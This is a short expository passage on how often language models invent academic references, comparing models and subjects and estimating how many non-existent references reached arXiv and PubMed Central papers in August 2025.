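Rates of invalid references still depend heavily on the model and the subject. *GhostCite* (2026) compared 13 models and found invalid references in 14 per cent of cases for DeepSeek and 95 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan, so a Chinese user's experience could depend largely on which Chinese program he chose. Access to online search made no consistent difference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an earlier test of GPT-4o, which found that 6 per cent of references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar disorders. Specialists, who ask about obscure subjects, may therefore get more fabricated references than casual users of the same program.

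People also continue to pass on non-existent references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers added in August 2025 alone contained 3,353 of them on the preprint server arXiv and 8,140 in the medical archive PubMed Central. They are spread across many papers, with a small number in each, which suggests that their authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking every entry.
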